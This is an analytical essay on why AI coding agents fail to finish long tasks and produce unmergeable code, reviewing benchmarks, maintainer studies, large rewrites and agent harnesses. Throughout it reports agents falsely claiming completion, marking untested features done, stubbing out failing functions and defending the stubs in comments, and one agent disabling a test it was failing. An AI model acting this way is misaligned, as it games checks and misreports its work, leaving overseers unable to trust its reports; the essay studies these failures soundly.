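Early in a project, faults are easy to find because almost everything fails. If the agent rebuilding tally checks its work by running both programs on random inputs and comparing the results, it has a better than even chance of catching a fault that affects one input in ten within seven comparisons. For a fault that affects one input in 10,000, it needs about 6,900 comparisons for the same chance. The rarer fault may be just as easy to fix, but finding it takes about a thousand times as much testing.

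The compiler project came close to an experiment on this question. At first the agents had hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Compiling Linux, however, was a single enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini then wrote a tool that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files, and if it failed, the agents could narrow the selection further. The agents made progress again and eventually got every file to compile.

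The bugs were the same before and after this change, so much of the difficulty must have come from not knowing where to look. But the tool also let the agents work on different bugs at the same time, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests given separately but only 51% when the requests were chained. If 51% is the share of whole chains completed, all-or-nothing grading could explain the entire drop, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time.

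Gupta's other findings don't have this problem. Agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the agents seldom found the mistake later. When Gupta asked them whether an implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. At that accuracy, an agent gains almost nothing by rereading its own code once the tests pass.

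Other benchmarks show signs of the same problem. *SWE-CoWork* found that 31% of the requirements Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete failed their tests. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 14 runs stopped with time left and scores of 0.75 or more. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, found that the coding agents fitted their work to the visible cases and delivered programs that looked complete but did not work.

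Missing feedback has the best support of the three reasons the end could be harder. *SWE-Residual* and the compiler project both include cases where agents failed to fix the remaining faults in one situation but could handle them in another. The evidence that fixes break other parts comes mostly from one project, and the idea that agents leave the hard parts until last is plausible but largely untested.

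### What a decisive test would record

Neither a final score nor a graph of the score over time can separate these explanations. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that repeated checkpoints show whether an agent's progress continues, stalls or is lost. These checkpoints would help detect regressions, but a stall could mean either that the agent had reached a hard requirement or that it could no longer see what was wrong.

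To settle the question, researchers would need to track each requirement separately, recording when the agent first worked on it, how many steps it spent, whether the requirement's hidden tests passed after each step, and whether a later change broke it. They would also need to measure how hard each requirement is by itself. For tally, they could remove the join command from a correct version of the program, ask an agent to write it again, and repeat this for each of the other seven commands. They could then compare the results with the agent's success on each command during a full rebuild.

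The order of the requirements should be random in some runs and up to the agent in others. Each requirement should get a fresh session, so that a long context can't cause the decline, and its own share of the budget, so that the last ones don't fail simply because time has run out. In some runs, the harness would replace the agent's earlier work with correct code before each new requirement. The explanations then predict different results:

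| Result | Explanation it would support |
| --- | --- |
| The agent meets a requirement equally often whether it comes first or last | All-or-nothing grading |
| Success falls only when the agent chooses the order | The agent leaves hard parts until last |
| Success falls in random order, even when the earlier code is correct, and late changes break more features | Parts interact |
| Success on late requirements recovers when the agent learns which ones are failing | Feedback runs out |

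More than one of these could be true of the same agent. The test would also need tasks that the agent has a reasonable chance of finishing. If half the runs end below 30% completion, as on LongCLI-Bench, very few will provide any information about the last requirement.

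## What is still missing when the tests pass?

Code that passes a task's tests may still lack documentation, new tests or a style that fits the project, and it sometimes has bugs that the tests don't catch. In a small METR study from August 2025, none of the agent's changes that METR reviewed was ready to use. In a larger study in 2026, METR estimated that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Both studies used models that are now old. Agents have since translated or rebuilt very large programs when an existing program or test suite defined the right result, but people still had to decide what to check and deal with what the checks missed.

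The person who has to accept code cares about more than whether its output is right. Suppose the user publishes tally as an open-source project, and an agent adds a command that removes duplicate rows. The command passes every test, but the manual doesn't mention it, its options have different names from those of the other commands, and it contains its own copy of the code that reads files. The agent also wrote no new tests for it, so the next programmer who breaks it will get no warning. Someone who runs the command once won't mind these problems, but the project's maintainer probably will, because he or she has to answer questions about the command and keep it working for years.

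In open-source projects, a contributor usually submits a change as a pull request. A maintainer then either merges it into the project or asks for improvements.

### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR's August 2025 study took 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness attempted the same tasks. The agent never saw the tests METR used to score it, which the developers had written for their own versions.

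The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and asked whether a maintainer could merge the result without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how many had each kind of defect:

| Defect | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
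| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five defects. Most of these defects would be easy to fix individually, but a change is mergeable only if it has none of them. As with completing every step of a long task, the chance of avoiding all five is lower than the chance of avoiding any one.

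One of the four changes that passed was a function for cutting a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. It did the same job as the developers' version, but the agent had ignored the library's existing counting function, added unnecessary type checks, and written inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four changes that passed, which is about a third of the time the developers took to do a whole task. For all 15 changes, it was 42 minutes. These estimates are rough, because METR made them by comparing each change with the developers' version and didn't ask the developers.

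Four changes are also too few to show how often working code is unacceptable. Even if half of all such changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects, as METR acknowledges.

### Maintainers review patches that pass SWE-bench

METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study and better-qualified reviewers. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, and most of the patches had already passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked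 the agents to write any. This made the standard more lenient than usual in that respect.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this correction, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points, and the maintainers' acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test pass rates.

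The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The human patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers may have recognised some and accepted them more readily, which would make the correction too small. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the larger gap reflects a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

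The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Poor quality includes verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions. The other two are errors in the program's behavior that the tests missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many that would previously have failed the tests now failed on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly by writing better code. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

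METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

These horizons are less reliable than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. The last column also seems to use the maintainers' raw decisions. If so, it exaggerates the gap, since a model needs to reach 74% of the human acceptance rate to have half of its patches accepted. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but is unsure whether the gap is growing.

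The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the estimate that half would be rejected may not hold for agents from late 2026. More recent figures on merged code don't settle this, because they leave out rejected changes. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of their working days, contributors produced more than an experienced developer could do in 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by AI models. But these contributors were people using AI, who could correct its work before submitting it.

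A merge doesn't always mean that anyone looked closely at the code, either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, and 44% had no human reviewer. METR's maintainers probably applied a much higher standard.

### The explanation from training

METR suggested in 2025 that the gap comes partly from reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Running tests is easy to automate, but judging whether a manual is clear or a design will be easy to change is much harder to automate. A model trained this way gets better at passing tests but isn't rewarded for documenting its work.

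Two of METR's results fit this account. In the 2025 study, defects in tests, documentation and formatting were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed, which suggests that getting code to work and making it acceptable are largely separate. METR later found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains over Opus 4 were mainly in code quality, so the explanation can't be that models only improve at what tests measure. Developers may have found ways to reward quality, for example by having another model judge the code. METR raised this possibility in 2025 and said the gap would be less of a lasting obstacle if such judging worked well.

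If agents fall short mainly on qualities that a program can't check, as the training explanation implies, they should do far better when a program can check almost everything the user wants. Several projects in 2026 came close to this, because the agents were copying software that already existed.

### A million checks and 19 regressions

Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Much of the work used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

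Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the agents could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The tests make more than a million checks. When Sumner merged the new code, it passed all of them on every platform, and the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

This is a far better result than anything in METR's studies, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. One came from a check that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside this kind of check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. That code was necessary, so a feature that reloads web pages during development broke for some users while still working in the developers' own builds.

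In another case, an agent put in a temporary number, with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it. Nobody replaced it, and a million checks didn't reveal the omission. As a result, Bun could keep track of only about 270,000 long filenames, down from 8.4 million, and real projects hit that limit.

People also did a lot of the work that made the tests useful. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. For example, when told to get the code to compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones and defended these workarounds in long comments. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph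 to justify it. Before the merge, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and read much of the new code beside the old.

Even then, Sumner wasn't confident enough to release it. On 8 July, 55 days after the merge, the new version was still available only as a preview, although Claude Code had been using it since mid-June. The period after all the tests passed had already lasted five times as long as the translation. Some of that time went on repairs, but the team also fixed old memory leaks, made the program smaller, and ran 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool. It also set up continuous testing with generated inputs, and people review the resulting fixes.

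### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub moved the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agents, from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Toub estimates that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the project used around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time.

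Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub led the work, but other people reviewed it and connected the new runtime to the products that use it. No human read all 800,000 lines. Instead, the team replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 pull requests, and kept releasing new versions throughout. This is a sensible way to find faults that tests miss, because problems can show up in use while only a small part of the program has changed.

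Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but that agents miss the program's hidden behaviour. New software is harder because often nobody knows the right result in advance. A team may have to try several designs before it knows how a screen should look or whether a feature should exist.

### Rebuilding games from the finished program

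Decompilation means working out a program's source code from the compiled file that users run. In the strictest form, the reconstructed code has to compile to the same file as the original, byte for byte, so an agent can check each attempt without asking a person.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that several decompilation projects, including those for GoldenEye 007 and Super Smash Bros. Melee, reached major milestones in autumn 2026. Volunteers had already put five or six years into many of them, and AI mostly finished the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. With an exact check, agents completed this last mile, but they started from the volunteers' work and relied on tools people had built to compare the old and new code.

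A byte-for-byte match shows that code behaves like the original, but not that it is pleasant to read or maintain. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one decompilation community closed in October because AI had made the work too easy. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* links the closure to a wave of "low-effort AI slop".

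*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a decompilation project that began without an exact check. In the first month, three agents rebuilt about 80% of a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, so the team thought the code was good. It was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic they considered unnecessary, and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones.

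The reviewing agent could compare these changes with the original game, but it often accepted them. The team had never defined what counted as correct and had asked for improvements to the game, so a deviation could be deliberate. If the coding agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the justification. Sumner had run into similar comments on Bun.

Heumann's team then set out to build an "oracle", a program that checks whether a reconstructed function does the same thing as the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that 83% of its functions matched the original byte for byte by October.

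### Training or feedback?

All three kinds of project fit the training explanation, but they fit equally well with the explanation that agents do better when they get feedback during the task on what is still wrong. This second explanation was also the best-supported reason why the end of a task might be harder, and it would hold however developers trained the model.

Heumann's first month is more useful for distinguishing the two explanations. METR's agent often wrote working code that was poorly presented, while Heumann's agents wrote well-presented code that didn't do what the original did. Heumann's result shouldn't have happened if training had simply made models good at correct behaviour and careless about everything else. In both cases, the agents did best on what they could easily check for themselves. METR's agent could run its code and see whether it solved the problem, whereas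 Heumann's agents could see that the game started but had no simple way to confirm that a particular function was right.

This doesn't rule out an effect of training, and the two projects differ in many other ways. None of the studies described here tested for that effect directly, which would mean training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding only one for documentation and maintainable code, and having maintainers review the code from both.

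### Standards the agent was never told

Another objection to METR's results is that the reviewers judged agents by rules the agents had never seen. A SWE-bench agent has only one attempt at a patch, and it may not know that a project prefers short functions or wants a changelog entry. A human contributor can ask, and can usually revise the patch after the maintainer comments. The human patches in METR's 2026 study were versions that projects had already accepted, so the study was partly comparing agents' first drafts with people's final ones. METR says that agents didn't have the same conditions as people, and that better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems.

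Missing information can affect the tests as well. OpenAI found that the problem descriptions, merged code and tests in coding benchmarks don't always match, because people wrote them while working together and often discussed the details at length. A test written for one solution can reject other valid ones.

In one of METR's 2025 tasks, the agent had to make Hypothesis generate test data for a type that a programmer had given a new name. It failed hidden tests for a case the request never mentioned, in which the programmer had registered their own rule for the new name. However, a comment on the request said to handle these names much like a related feature, so a careful reader might have looked up how that feature worked. In another task, the agent's function returned a list, while the developers' version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify which was right, and the tests didn't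 check.

Unstated rules can't explain every rejection. In the 2026 study, maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code or not solving the reported problem, which any contributor already knows to avoid.

Some evaluations have tested what happens when people do state their standards, with mixed results. In 2025 METR told its agent to run the project's automatic style checks if there were any, but three of the four changes that passed the tests still had formatting, style or type errors. The prompt didn't mention documentation, which may partly explain why documentation was missing. Newer models follow such instructions better. On SlopCodeBench, the anti-slop prompt made GPT 5.5's code much cleaner but didn't help it pass more tests. On SWE-CoWork, giving GPT-6 Astra complete requirements raised its test score but not the number of assignments it completed.

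Instructions therefore seem to help more with style than with getting every requirement right. But maintainers didn't review the improved code in any of these experiments. The most informative experiment would give one group of agents only the problem description, a second group the project's written guidelines as well, and a third group a maintainer's comments on its first attempt. If the third group's patches were merged as often as human ones, most of the gap METR found would be due to the agents getting only one try.

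## Which changes help agents finish long tasks?

The changes with the most support either give an agent feedback on what is still wrong with its work or make use of time it would have left unused. Most specialised harnesses are supported only by a few demonstration runs. METR compared two popular harnesses with its own simpler ones in February 2026, and neither popular harness did significantly better. On another benchmark, however, changing the harness nearly doubled one model's score. Training on long runs can make agents more persistent, but if the runs are too long, agents learn to keep working needlessly.

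A remedy that changes only one thing can also test an explanation of why agents fail. If agents stop early because they lose track of what remains, a written list should fix the problem, but it should make no difference if they lack the ability to do the rest. Most harnesses add a list, notes, checks and extra agents all at once, so a better result doesn't show which addition mattered.

### A list on which everything is failing

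Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes a harness that spreads a project over many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. An "initializer" agent runs once at the start. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a blog that summarises the post, this agent writes a setup script, a file for progress notes and a list of more than 200 features. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* explains that every feature starts marked as failing. In each later session, a coding agent reads the notes and the history of changes, builds one feature, tests it in a browser and updates the list. It may change only a feature's pass/fail status, not its description.

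*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that agents in later sessions would see how much already worked and wrongly declare the whole project finished. The list is meant to prevent this. Agents also tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, which building one feature at a time is meant to address. But the list depends on agents filling it in accurately, and they often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

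Anthropic started each session with an empty context window because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "context anxiety", which made it wrap up work too early. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this in the same harness, so the resets had become "dead weight", and Anthropic's next harness went back to one continuous session with compaction. The resets therefore seem to have compensated for a weakness in one model. Their removal is little evidence of how much harm a long context does, because compaction also shortens the context.

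Neither method recovers a fact that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps the full record of a run outside the context window, so the agent can look up parts of it later. If lost information causes many failures on long tasks, this should help. Anthropic reports that sessions start faster on the new service, but not whether agents finish more work.

### A separate evaluator

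In its second post, from March 2026, Anthropic reports that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The new harness therefore divides the job among three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. If the result scores too low on any criterion, the generator has to try again.

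Anthropic gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker, with both running Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, and it produced a game that its designer could play up to a wall that was too high to jump.

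This comparison is only a demonstration, since each side had one run and the harness's designer judged the results. The planner had also turned the request into 16 features, so the two runs weren't building the same thing. A fairer comparison would give both the same specification and let the single agent spend as much as the harness did, perhaps on 20 separate attempts.

Anthropic tested which parts of its harness were needed by removing them. It first cut so much at once that the results got worse and it couldn't tell which missing part was responsible. It then removed one part at a time, and while doing so switched to the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The generator could now work for over two hours without having the job split into stages, but without the planner it built programs with fewer features. The evaluator was no longer needed for jobs the model could do reliably alone, but it still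 found gaps in harder ones, such as a music program that took about four hours and cost $124 to build. Its first review found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and its second found that the record button still didn't record anything.

The generator had left these gaps in a program that looked complete, which fits the explanation that agents leave work unfinished when they get no feedback that it is wrong. But the evaluator is also a language model, and at first it would find real problems, dismiss them as minor and approve the work anyway. It still missed some bugs after Anthropic rewrote the evaluator's instructions several times. Anthropic nevertheless found it much easier to make the evaluator critical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

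### Loops that don't let the agent stop

Some harnesses send the agent back to work when it tries to finish. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph" loop is a short script that restarts the agent with the same instructions every time it stops. A stop hook is a check that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn, and it can keep the agent working. OpenAI's Codex has a "goal mode" that works similarly. These loops are easy to build. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that someone could build a working long-running agent in an evening from a script and a task file.

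Such loops should help agents that stop while they still have useful work to do. The AutoLab replay supports this, since scores rose when another run took over from each agent that quit. But telling the same agent to continue doesn't always work. On SkillHorizon, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted again when the harness prompted it to confirm that it had finished. Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a similar failure in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Lin asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a web browser and repeatedly told it to "keep going", but it lost track of the job and often declared success when it was far from done.

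A loop can also waste effort. If the agent has already fixed the bug, or a fault outside its control blocks the task, more rounds only use more compute and give it more chances to do damage. On ImpasseBench, agents did better when they had a way to stop and ask for help.

Every loop also needs some way to decide when to end, and a poor check rewards false claims of success. Suppose that each round has a chance $f$ of finishing the job. The check always accepts finished work, but it also accepts unfinished work with probability $q$. The chance that the loop ends with the job really done is

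$$P(\text{done}) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,q}$$

The loop's value depends heavily on the quality of its check. In an invented example where $f$ is 10% and the check accepts half of all unfinished work, only 18% of loops end with a finished job, little better than the 10% from a single round. If the check accepts just one unfinished job in 20, 69% of loops end with a finished job, though the average loop then takes about seven rounds instead of two. The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't tamper with the check, but on ImpasseBench one agent disabled the test it was failing.

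### Two thousand agents and one web browser

After the "keep going" method failed, Lin tried having many agents work on the browser. In the first version, all the agents had the same role and coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents got about as much done as one to three would have. They also avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

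Cursor then gave agents separate roles, including a judge that decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. It later dropped the judge because agents seemed good enough at following instructions to the end. It also had one agent both plan and supervise the work. That agent began to claim completion too early, stop its workers for no reason and do their tasks itself. Lin thinks the agent had too many jobs at once, but the missing judge may have contributed.

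In the final design, planners divide the work into tasks and can hand part of it to subplanners, but they write no code. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and sends back a report, including any concerns. A planner keeps receiving these reports after it decides to stop, so stopping too early doesn't end the project.

The choice of model also mattered. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 kept its focus better, while Claude Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier and take shortcuts when convenient", according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*. This difference doesn't hold for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in general, since GPT-5.5 typically stopped much earlier than Claude Opus 4.7 on AutoLab.

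The system ran for a week without human intervention and wrote over a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview published by Willison (2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents were working at once at its peak.

People soon disputed whether the browser worked. On 16 January, two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 versions compiled cleanly either. By 19 January Cursor had added build instructions, and Willison got the browser to run, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and Willison's blog were legible but had obvious glitches. JavaScript, which many websites need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while the engine was unfinished. Cursor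 had also said the browser was built from scratch, but the agents had used existing libraries for some parts, such as page layout. Lin attributes this to instructions that didn't specify which parts the agents had to write themselves.

The failed builds resulted partly from Cursor's design. When Cursor required every change to be fully correct, one small error could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor therefore let agents submit code with small errors, so part of its speed came from leaving last-mile fixes until later. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests a final clean-up before any release.

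A browser may not need as many agents as Cursor used. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes responded to Cursor's project by building a basic browser in three days with a single Codex agent. The browser had 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust libraries and displayed Willison's blog well apart from a missing image. However, a skilled programmer steered that agent throughout, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's agents once a run had begun. Cursor's million lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. Red Hot Cyber quotes a former Mozilla engineer who called the code bloated, since two other independent browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each.

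Cursor has since turned the research into a product. The company reports in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* that its long-running agents produced much larger pull requests than its other agents, with similar merge rates. That is a good result if large changes are normally harder to get merged. But users chose which agent to give each job, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

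### Do specialised harnesses beat simple ones?

In a controlled comparison in February, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. It also measured GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has several copies of the model propose and rate each action before carrying one out. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate instructions than ReAct and Triframe, which are METR's harnesses, and tell the agent to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Their developers have also optimised them for their own models.

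METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably slightly worse, if there was any difference. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The specialised harnesses also had some drawbacks in these runs. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be biased towards ticking items off a list and against unticking them. If so, a written list can stop an agent from abandoning a bad approach.

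*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives contrary evidence. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The table compares the team's own general-purpose harness, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
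| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

(Correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task then raised the 78% to 95%.)

The team isn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The second possibility would reconcile the two studies. A harness that doesn't suit a model can greatly reduce its performance, as SkillHorizon's original harness seems to have done with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a more sophisticated harness adds little if the simple one already works well.

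METR's result also doesn't rule out that the remedies described above help. Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a separate evaluator that could reject work, and METR thinks that telling agents not to give up early could help moderately. Chen and colleagues write that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, but they list the relative contributions of model and harness as an open problem.

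### Training on long tasks

Explanations that blame training for bad stopping decisions lacked an experiment that varied the training until *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026). Agents trained on short recorded runs gave up too soon, those trained on runs of intermediate length persisted productively, and those trained on very long runs kept acting when there was no need. So training can make agents stop too early or too late. The best recipe was to train on all the short runs first and then on a selected half of the long ones. It produced more reliable agents than training on all the long runs, and it cost less.

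Other projects use reinforcement learning on long tasks:

- *T1* (2026) trained a model on terminal tasks with runs of up to 300 or more tool calls. The reward depended on how many of a task's checks passed, so a nearly finished run earned more than a hopeless one. The model scored 27.9% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.4. (This is probably an average partial score, since even the best model in the benchmark's October results fully completed a smaller share of the tasks.)
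- *KLong* (2026) split long recorded runs into pieces for the first stage of training, then used reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. It reports large gains over comparable models on very long tasks, and some improvement on other coding tasks.
- *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained agents to use ordinary files as memory, with rewards only for success on the task itself. This addresses the information that agents lose when their context fills up.

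A higher score on a long benchmark could come from better programming, a better ability to sustain work over many steps, or both. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a model on tasks up to a certain length and compare its gains at that length with its gains on tasks several times longer. The headline results of *T1* and *KLong* don't include this comparison.

### Rewarding runs before they end

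Reinforcement learning is harder on long tasks partly because agents so rarely succeed. A common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If attempt $i$ out of $m$ gets reward $s_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = s_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

When every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time.

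Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, get around this by stopping each run after 40 steps and having a language model score what the agent has done so far against a weighted checklist written for that task. An agent might earn points for reproducing the bug, finding the right part of the code or recovering from a wrong idea. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the checklists in advance by comparing earlier successful and failed runs.

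The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on SWE-bench Verified and tested it on tasks from the same benchmark that it hadn't trained on:

| Steps used for training | Reward | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 44.5% |
| Whole run | Final tests | 49.7% |
| First 40 steps | Final tests | 49.8% |
| First 40 steps | Checklist | 51.6% |

The checklist's lead of 1.9 points over ordinary training is small, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. The 52.7% reduction in training tokens is more convincing, though it doesn't count the preparation of the checklists. One reason for the reduction is that the method discarded fewer groups of attempts because the attempts in a group didn't differ, only 9.9% compared with 34.3% under ordinary training.

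The checklist score only weakly predicts success. When one attempt at a task passed the final tests and another failed, the score ranked them correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is still better than Srinivasan and colleagues did when they tried to distinguish between attempts at the same task.

A related method also worked without any training. The judge used lessons from other tasks to choose which unfinished attempts to continue. When it based its choices on only the first 20 steps, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 64.8% of tasks, compared with 58.6% when the choice was random. Yao and colleagues observed that agents rarely abandon a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug, which would explain why some failures are visible so early. Srinivasan and colleagues' predictors had less information about each run, so they may have missed these early signs.

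SWE-bench tasks are short, however, and runs in the ordinary training averaged about 60 steps. A reward based on the first 40 steps can teach an agent to start well, but on a job that takes thousands of steps, it can't teach the agent to notice a missing feature near the end, avoid breaking earlier work or judge when to stop. Scoring later parts of the run might teach those skills, but the experiment scored only the opening steps.
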